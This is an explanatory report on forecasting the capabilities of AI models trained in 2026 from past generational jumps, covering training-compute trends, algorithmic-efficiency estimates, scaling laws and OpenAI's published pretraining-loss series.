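# Forecasting the capabilities of AI systems trained in 2026 from past generational jumps, and how reliable such forecasts are

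## What a model generation is and what a forecast from past jumps claims

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in numbered series, and a major step in a series, such as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to its GPT-4, is called a generation. Because several of these steps brought large gains, forecasters began to measure how much one generation improved on the last and extrapolate from that to predict what the next models will be able to do. Most such forecasts concern the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date.

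### The GPT series and its rivals

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and it impressed people by producing a few plausible sentences in a row. Its most admired sample, a story about unicorns in the Andes, was heavily cherry-picked, and its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Those details come from Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, one of the best-known forecasts from past jumps, written about a year after GPT-4 came out. GPT-3, released in 2020, could do simple useful jobs after seeing a few worked examples, such as correcting grammar, drafting marketing copy or writing very short programs. GPT-4, released in March 2023, wrote and debugged fairly complicated code and outscored the vast majority of high-school students on the SAT and other school exams.

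OpenAI released the next two models in 2025. GPT-4.5 was very large but disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 came out in August and did better than GPT-4.5 on many practical tasks, including coding and search.

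OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), promoted it as a generational leap. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Much of the rest of the announcement concerned computer use. OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as a model for the hardest professional projects.

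Anthropic's competing model is Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Google's competing model is Gemini 4, which comes in versions named Argon and Carbon. No company led on every test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% to Gemini 4 Carbon's 61.2% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, but 51.4% to Carbon's 53.9% on a test of business workflows.

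### How developers train and test a model

Training starts with pretraining, which is usually the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use.

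Everything after that is post-training. In one common form, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In another, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Both are reinforcement learning. From about September 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Post-training can matter as much as size. Situational Awareness cites an early OpenAI result in which human raters liked a small post-trained model as much as a model more than a hundred times larger that had no post-training.

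Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Forecasters usually compare it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The count normally covers only the final training run and leaves out the experiments before it. If a large model writes training data for a small one, there is no agreed rule on whether the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total.

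Testers measure what a finished model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When researchers published the MATH benchmark in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of its problems, which come from high-school competitions. By the middle of 2022 the figure was 50%, and two years later it was over 90%. A benchmark with scores like these is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them.

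Hardly any single test spans GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, which makes the generations hard to compare. Epoch AI found that most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 scored non-trivially had saturated before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, and its o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Comparing gains in percentage points does not help much either, because going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%.

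Whether a model has saturated a test can depend on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and scored 100% with a harness adapted to its maker's system and 70.3% with the standard one.

### Why the generation number is a poor unit

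For a while the number did track something. Up to GPT-4, each whole step in the GPT series meant roughly a hundred times more training compute, and a bigger training run was the main difference a user could point to. It was never the only one. By a rough estimate in Situational Awareness, about half of the increase in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from better algorithms. (Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date.)

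GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model whose final training run used less compute than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI's exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a plausible explanation. Most developers had been using about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. With new reasoning techniques, tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. A developer that might once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold cut in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

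OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the same training, which might have produced a still better model, because a larger model is slower and more expensive to run through practice problems, good problems take time to write, and Anthropic's coding models were putting OpenAI under pressure. On this account, commercial deadlines had a considerable influence on GPT-5's size. The claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5 did.

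Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Once post-training makes up a large part of the budget, tripling it adds substantially to the total, so the next flagship would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cites major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (work on making a model act as people intend). This is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation but does not confirm it.

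Model names are partly accidental. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had kept that name, the "jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5" would have involved more compute and a smaller gain in ability than it did.

Generations also vary in length. GPT-3 came about a year after GPT-2, GPT-4 nearly three years after GPT-3, GPT-5 about 29 months after that, and GPT-6 Astra 13 months after GPT-5. In the longer gaps OpenAI and its rivals kept releasing other models, which may explain why people disagreed so much about GPT-5. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford reported that the testers he trusted saw an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real gain in mathematical work. Epoch AI compared the model with GPT-4 and found a large improvement. It used the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR of how long a task, in skilled-human working time, a model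 can complete at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. Both judgements can be right, since the testers were presumably comparing GPT-5 with the models they had been using the month before.

A small change in version number can also come with a large improvement. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2 and from 27.6% to 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's own results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gains can't be compared directly because the tests differ, but nobody could have predicted their sizes from the version numbers.

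### Which systems count as trained in 2026

A forecast about "systems trained in 2026" must define which models it covers. Developers rarely publish training dates, but release dates are public, so the practical definition is a model released during 2026.

Release dates are an imperfect substitute for training dates. A model released in January 2026 was mostly trained in 2025, and one that finishes training in December may not reach the public until the following spring. Safety work lengthens the delay between training and release. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add tests after deciding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Developers never release some trained models, which they shelve or keep for internal use.

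A model's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data stop, is indirect evidence of when it was trained, because training on those data cannot have ended earlier. The software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* (TrustList, 2026) lists a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for that model, so at least part of its training took place between then and its release on 17 November. *Claude Fable 5.2* (TrustList, 2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Anthropic's model. Both models therefore belong to 2026 on either definition, though a developer can update an older model with fresh data, in which case much of the pretraining may be older than the cutoff suggests.

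### The inference and its parts

Situational Awareness lays out each step of such a forecast. It estimates that effective compute grew by about 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, alongside improvements that turned a raw text predictor into a usable chatbot. It puts the rate of growth at about half an order of magnitude a year from more compute and another half from better algorithms. It then assumes this rate will hold through 2027, which gives a best guess of about five further orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. Finally, it reasons that if the first jump led from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, a second of the same size should lead to something like an expert, able to do the work of an AI researcher.

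Any of these can go wrong while the others are sound.

The gap between two model generations can only be measured as accurately as the generations themselves. The essay's highest estimate of GPT-4's training compute is five times its lowest, and because tests have saturated, few scores are left for checking the gap by comparing the models' abilities.

An estimated growth rate depends on the period it is measured over. Compute grew a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 within about a year, which the essay describes as an unusual catch-up. A forecaster who had only that jump would have estimated growth at four times the long-run pace. The forecast total also depends on the end date. Growth of one order of magnitude a year gives a factor of 10,000 over four years, but more than 50,000 over the roughly four and three-quarter years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027.

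Whether the rate continues is an empirical question. Another hundredfold step would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, according to Transformer, and OpenAI did not take that step. Someone who had extended the compute trend to GPT-5 would have badly overestimated its pretraining compute. Yet the gain in time horizon stayed in line with its longer trend, because reasoning methods made up the difference. A forecast can therefore be right about ability for the wrong reason, in which case its success is weak evidence that the same method will work next time.

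The translation is the least precise part. A scale that runs from preschooler to high-schooler has no unit, so "the same distance again" is a matter of judgement, and the essay concedes that comparing models with people is difficult and flawed. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that are often made together. The first, which experiments can refute, is that a model's error rate falls as a power law of compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. The second is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They consider this second claim unfalsifiable as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. A forecaster could therefore predict the error rate of a 2026 model exactly and still have no basis for saying what the model can do.

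High scores on hard tasks also do not guarantee that a model is useful for work. Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted. The staff of Every, a company of about thirty people, tried the model on their own coding, writing and design, and Zvi quotes the company's verdict that nobody who tested it switched back to it.

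## Projecting from training compute and efficiency

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the forecast in Situational Awareness using a method he called "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. He mostly counts orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A forecaster can estimate the orders of magnitude from each factor separately and add the results.

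### Aschenbrenner's count

He starts with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute: about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Over a longer period, compute for frontier systems grew a little over threefold a year (about half an order of magnitude). He thinks a further increase of two orders of magnitude by the end of 2027 is very likely, which would require a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He calls an increase of three orders of magnitude plausible, which would require $100 billion or more.

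Efficiency gains cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. GPT-4 cost about as much per token at launch as the much weaker GPT-3 had, which also suggests that efficiency improved. Aschenbrenner expected further efficiency gains of one to three orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of two.

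The last part is "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. On a set of METR's tasks for AI agents, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, the released version 20%, and a later version with better post-training and tools nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner thought such gains were roughly as large as those from compute, but he had no common scale for them and left them out of the total. He expected further gains from letting a model absorb a company's documents as a new employee would, operate a computer, and think for longer.

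He quantified only the gain from longer thinking. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could usefully spend on a problem correspond to a few minutes of work. Millions of tokens, four orders of magnitude more, correspond to months. Jones found in 2021 that, in the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra compute during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved the same way, being able to use millions of tokens effectively would be worth about three orders of magnitude of training compute.

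His central guesses for compute and efficiency add up to four orders of magnitude, but his best guess for the total is five. The $100 billion cluster would supply the difference, so the 100,000-fold figure depends on a purchase he considered plausible rather than likely. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, compute contributed between 3.3 and 4 orders of magnitude and efficiency one or two, but in the projection compute contributes only two or three. A second jump of the same size would therefore depend more on efficiency, which is much harder to measure.

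### Training compute after GPT-4

If GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range, training compute grew by a factor of 67, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That growth took 2.75 years, which is about 4.6x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, and a summary of Epoch AI's findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This rate is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for spending and hardware. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year, which together imply that compute grew 5.2x a year.

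Extending 5x a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives the following.

| Date | Trend at 5x a year | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3: about 3 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26 |
| September 2026 | 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP | GPT-6 Astra: none found |

Grok 3 and Grok 4 are models from xAI. Grok 4 fell short of the trend by a factor of 1.7, or about four months of growth, a small error for a 28-month projection.

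The trend fit much less well in December 2024. It implied nearly 17 times GPT-4's compute by then, but the leading models had used about as much as GPT-4 or at most around twice that. Epoch AI's data contain no model above 10^26 FLOP before Grok 3. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, attributed the lull to developers' incentives. Efficiency keeps improving, so a developer that waits can train a better model with the same compute. A cluster also costs about ten times as much as one training run on it, so a $300 million run requires at least $3 billion of equipment. Compute therefore tends to rise in bursts, and a forecast that assumes steady growth can be off by a factor of eight partway through a three-year period even if it is right at the end.

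Growth of 4x to 6x a year gives a range of 2.6 × 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP for September 2026. OpenAI disclosed little that narrows this range. According to Axios, it described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). In late September, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, though that entry may have been out of date.

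A rough estimate starts from Erdil's figure of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a run on 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Astra's Blackwell chips do roughly two and a half times as many operations per second at the same numerical precision, so 100,000 of them would do about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a run of the same length. The trend value is more than seven times that. Additional chips, a longer run or lower precision could have raised Astra's total, and "more than 100,000" is a minimum, but Astra probably still fell below the 5x line.

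Informal estimates for other 2026 models also fall below the trend. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model that was "probably Mythos 5", which is about a third of the trend value for the middle of the year. Such estimates start from model size. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that 120 tokens per active parameter may be the best ratio. Compute is then 6 × 120 × N², where N is the number of active parameters, so 10^27 FLOP corresponds to an N of about 1.2 trillion. By this reasoning, Anthropic's Mythos was plausibly among the first models large enough to make full use of that much compute. These estimates are weak evidence because nobody outside the company can check the assumed ratio or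 size.

The growth rate could also drop. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster to stay on the trend.

### A hundred times more compute per generation

Some forecasters count generations instead of years and allow a factor of 100 for each. Starting from GPT-4, this gives 2 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5 and 2 × 10^29 for GPT-6. (Transformer's figure of 10^27 for GPT-5 uses the same rule with a rounder starting point.)

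Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts GPT-5's compute at around a fifth of Grok 4's, which makes it about 10^26 FLOP. That is five times GPT-4's compute but only a twentieth of what the rule requires.

The available hardware rules out 2 × 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If 100,000 H100s do 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, Colossus 2 would need about eleven years to do 2 × 10^29 FLOP, but less than four months to do the 5x trend value of 5.6 × 10^27.

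The hundredfold rule worked for GPT-4 because it came nearly three years after GPT-3, and training compute growing 5x a year increases a hundredfold in just under three years. GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5, and in that time compute would grow only about sixfold at the same rate. A growth rate per generation is a yearly rate combined with an assumed release schedule, which OpenAI has since changed.

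The yearly trend would not have predicted GPT-5's training compute either. It gave more than 9 × 10^26 FLOP for August 2025, about nine times the estimate for that model. The trend describes the largest runs in the industry, and any one company can choose to train a smaller model. GPT-5 nevertheless performed about as well as Grok 4. The developer with the largest training run does not necessarily have the best model, because developers differ in how efficiently they use compute.

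### How fast efficiency improves

Efficiency estimates describe how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated 3x a year for pretraining, using data from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures, including a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Estimates that include more recent models and some post-training are higher.

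Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model. It gives each AI model a capability score C, combined from many benchmarks, and relates the score to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here b represents the quality of the developer's methods and data, and k is the gain in capability from a tenfold increase in compute. To find k, the researchers compared models from the same family, which share most of their methods but differ in compute. They then calculated b for every model and tracked how it rose over time. A yearly rise of Δb improves capability as much as multiplying compute by 10^(Δb/k), which came to about 6x a year.

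The weak point in this calculation is k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. Halving k therefore squares the result, from 6x a year to 36x. The main estimate of k came from only 12 models in three families of Meta's Llama series. As a result, the 95% intervals across model families run from 2x to 50x.

A more direct method needs no such formula. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher picked a score on an index of ten benchmarks and listed each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had done so. He fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date and repeated this for other scores. The median slope implied that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16x a year. An average using weights he chose by judgement was close to 60x.

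The slopes behind those two numbers range from about 2x a year at one score to 30,000x at another. Scher points out one cause. Grok 3 was the first model in his data to pass 45 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark about a week later with much less compute. The gap reflected how much compute xAI had used, not a tenfold advance in a week. A critic replying to the post argued that two such models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were responsible for the high result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely. The median has been more stable than the headline figure of 60x. Scher's own overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

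Epoch AI's review of these studies gives a best guess that efficiency improves 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Its author, who worked on some of the estimates, says the answer might be different on another day. The interval becomes much wider when compounded over the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, as the table shows. The last column also includes compute growth of 5x a year.

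| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Gain over 3.5 years | In orders of magnitude | Effective compute, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2024 study of pretraining | 47x | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 530x | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess | 3,200x | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 16,000x | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 million x | 6.2 | 8.7 |

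The uncertainty in efficiency spans 4.5 orders of magnitude, while the range of 4x to 6x a year for compute growth spans only 0.6 orders of magnitude over the same period.

### Catch-up efficiency and frontier efficiency

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's post is about catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls after one developer has reached it. A forecast of the best model of 2026 needs frontier efficiency, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable model at a given amount of compute.

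Catch-up can be much faster. A follower can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT while using 3% of the compute. But distillation requires the large model to exist first. Distilling models trained with 10^25 FLOP lets developers reproduce their abilities with less compute, but it doesn't show how to surpass them with another 10^25 FLOP. Followers also know that the goal is reachable and may know roughly how the leader got there. If the leader used more compute than necessary, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 3, the first reduction in compute is easy.

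Nobody can observe frontier efficiency directly. To measure it, someone would have to train a model with old methods and a modern budget. Researchers instead train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the efficiency gain from better algorithms depends on scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The modern transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the change from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and a better balance between model size and amount of data accounts for most of the rest. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers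 a 100,000-fold increase in compute, and they did not test improvements in data or post-training.

If the finding holds at larger scales, it undermines Aschenbrenner's method of adding compute and efficiency gains as separate terms. Some of what he counts as steady progress from new algorithms would be the growing benefit of old ones as compute rises, so a slowdown in compute would also slow efficiency gains. Epoch AI attributes much of the remaining gain to better training data, partly because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Gains from better data might continue through a slowdown.

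Scher made a prediction that could test the catch-up rate. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored just above 65 on his index in September 2025 after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. He predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. His critic predicted 3 × 10^23. Their forecasts differed much less than their opinions of the method, and an outcome near either number would provide little evidence about the frontier.

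### Aschenbrenner's forecast against 2026

The compute part of his forecast has held up well. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4 gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, somewhat less than Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26. His "very likely" level for the end of 2027 was about 2 × 10^27. If the informal estimates above 10^27 are right, the industry had covered most of the distance from GPT-4 to that level by mid-2026.

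His efficiency rate, about 3x a year, is now at the low end of the estimates, partly because he counted reasoning and other post-training gains as unhobbling, whereas some of the higher estimates include them. A forecaster who uses 10x a year and then adds unhobbling counts those gains twice.

Longer thinking, one of the unhobbling gains he expected, came within months with the first reasoning models. One estimate in Epoch AI's review is that these models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as roughly 10x more training compute would have achieved. He had suggested a gain equivalent to three orders of magnitude more compute, but for much longer thinking than those models did. Computer use has come too, as GPT-6.2 Astra's OSWorld score shows. There is weaker evidence of a model that settles in like a new colleague, given Zvi's complaint that Astra was poor at working out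 what its user wanted.

Whether effective compute has made a second jump of five orders of magnitude depends on which rate of efficiency gain in the table is used. At 3x a year, it had not by September 2026, while at 6x it just had. At 60x, which is a catch-up rate, it would have done so by about March 2025, shortly after GPT-4.5 disappointed its users. This is a good reason not to use catch-up rates to forecast the frontier.

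If efficiency was improving by more than 3x a year all along, then the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was also larger than Aschenbrenner thought, and matching it requires more progress. A forecaster has to use the same rate for both jumps. Much of the uncertainty then cancels, because at steady rates a jump that took four years takes another four. The forecast therefore depends on whether the rates have changed. Compute growth has slowed from about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to about 0.7. At the later rate, repeating just the compute part of the first jump would take until the middle of 2028. To repeat the whole jump by the end of 2027, efficiency or unhobbling has to have sped up. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks efficiency may have sped up since the rise of post-training, but the data are too poor to settle it.

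The deadline for Aschenbrenner's boldest claim, that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is the end of that year. Brockman told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, but Axios reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Letting users decide is a much looser standard than requiring a model to do a researcher's whole job.

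### Erdil's forecast of size and price

Erdil's forecast from early 2025 covered a shorter period and was more specific. He expected the next models from the leading developers to use around 100,000 H100s and typically 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and to have about ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Larger models cost more to run, so he expected prices to rise two- to threefold at first and output speed to fall by about half.

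He estimated the effect of the extra compute by converting it into months of efficiency gains. If efficiency doubles every five months, a tenfold increase in compute equals about 17 months of gains. Adding the ten months left in 2025 gave 27 months' worth of progress by December, more than in the two years since GPT-4. He expected an improvement at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

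Erdil supported this with Grok 3, which used 10 to 15 times more compute than Grok 2 and was far better. Grok 3 looked much less impressive for its size when compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that comparison mixes the effect of compute with the effect of xAI's weaker methods. Comparing two models from one company comes closer to isolating compute, though Erdil acknowledged that this comparison is still imperfect because xAI was also catching up on methods.

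The compute forecast was about right for xAI and about three times too high for GPT-5. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates that GPT-5 has 300 to 900 billion parameters, assuming OpenAI designed it to fit on servers with eight chips. OpenAI has not confirmed any figure. The price forecast was too high for GPT-5 and too low for GPT-4.5. OpenAI launched GPT-5 at the same price as GPT-4o for output and half the price for input. GPT-4.5, which unlike GPT-5 was a large scale-up, cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for output and 30 times as much for input. Erdil had assumed that OpenAI's next successful model would be bigger, but reasoning training allowed the company to sell a smaller one instead.

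## Projecting from pretraining loss

Aschenbrenner and Erdil both needed a figure for efficiency, the input that forecasters know least about. Pretraining loss avoids this problem because developers can measure it directly on a finished model. More compute, better algorithms and better data all lower it, so forecasters don't have to estimate how much each contributed. Outsiders could rarely use it for frontier models because developers kept their figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of figures going back to 2022, which show loss falling about seven times faster in 2026 than in the years before.

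### What the number means

To calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity, a tester looks up the probability the model assigned to each token it had to predict, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token.

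Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.4. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.22 and 0.92, and the loss is their average, about 0.92. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is also called log-perplexity. In the example it is 2.5, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. GPT-4's log-perplexity on OpenAI's test was about 0.91, so its perplexity was also about 2.5, and it typically gave the correct token a probability of around 40%. Small differences in log-perplexity matter more than they seem to, because a fall of 0.1 cuts perplexity by almost a tenth.

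### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

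DeepMind's published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. This is the loss on general text. It isn't comparable with GPT-4's 0.91, which was for code, because code is more predictable. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data would require a hundred times the compute and reduce the loss to 1.81. Although the total would fall only slightly, the part above the floor E would halve, from about 0.25 to 0.12. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's data would get no lower than 1.85, because the data term would still be 0.163.

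The floor, E, is hard to estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published chart, refitted the formula, and got a value of 1.82. The formula's constants also change with a better algorithm or a cleaner dataset, so a forecaster extending the law over several years has to guess how they will change as well as how large N and D will become.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

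OpenAI showed with GPT-4 how well this can work when the recipe stays fixed. It trained small models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted a simpler version of the law to their losses, with one term for compute in place of the separate terms for size and data, and extrapolated to GPT-4. According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began and used no partial results from it. The final loss, measured on OpenAI's own codebase, was very close to the prediction.

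If training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest of the small models used to forecast its loss took at most 2 × 10^21, about half as much as GPT-2. Few other accurate forecasts in this field have extrapolated so far beyond their data.

But OpenAI knew its own compute budget and training method, and was predicting the loss of a run that had already started. Someone outside the company who wants to predict the loss of next year's model knows neither, and has to extrapolate from how losses have changed over time. That method is much less reliable, and it was hard to apply in 2026.

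### OpenAI's loss series

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to agree on common limits, based partly on loss, that none would cross until they could monitor their models better. The chart covers 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, and Pachocki's text gives approximate numbers for a few of them. Microsoft then tested its own MAI-2 base model on the same data, with OpenAI's permission. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, gave the result in a statement that Zvi quotes.

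| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 2.48 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | close to MAI-2 | about 2.3 | none named |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 | none named |
| OpenAI's strongest models of 2026 | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
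| An unnamed OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | unknown |

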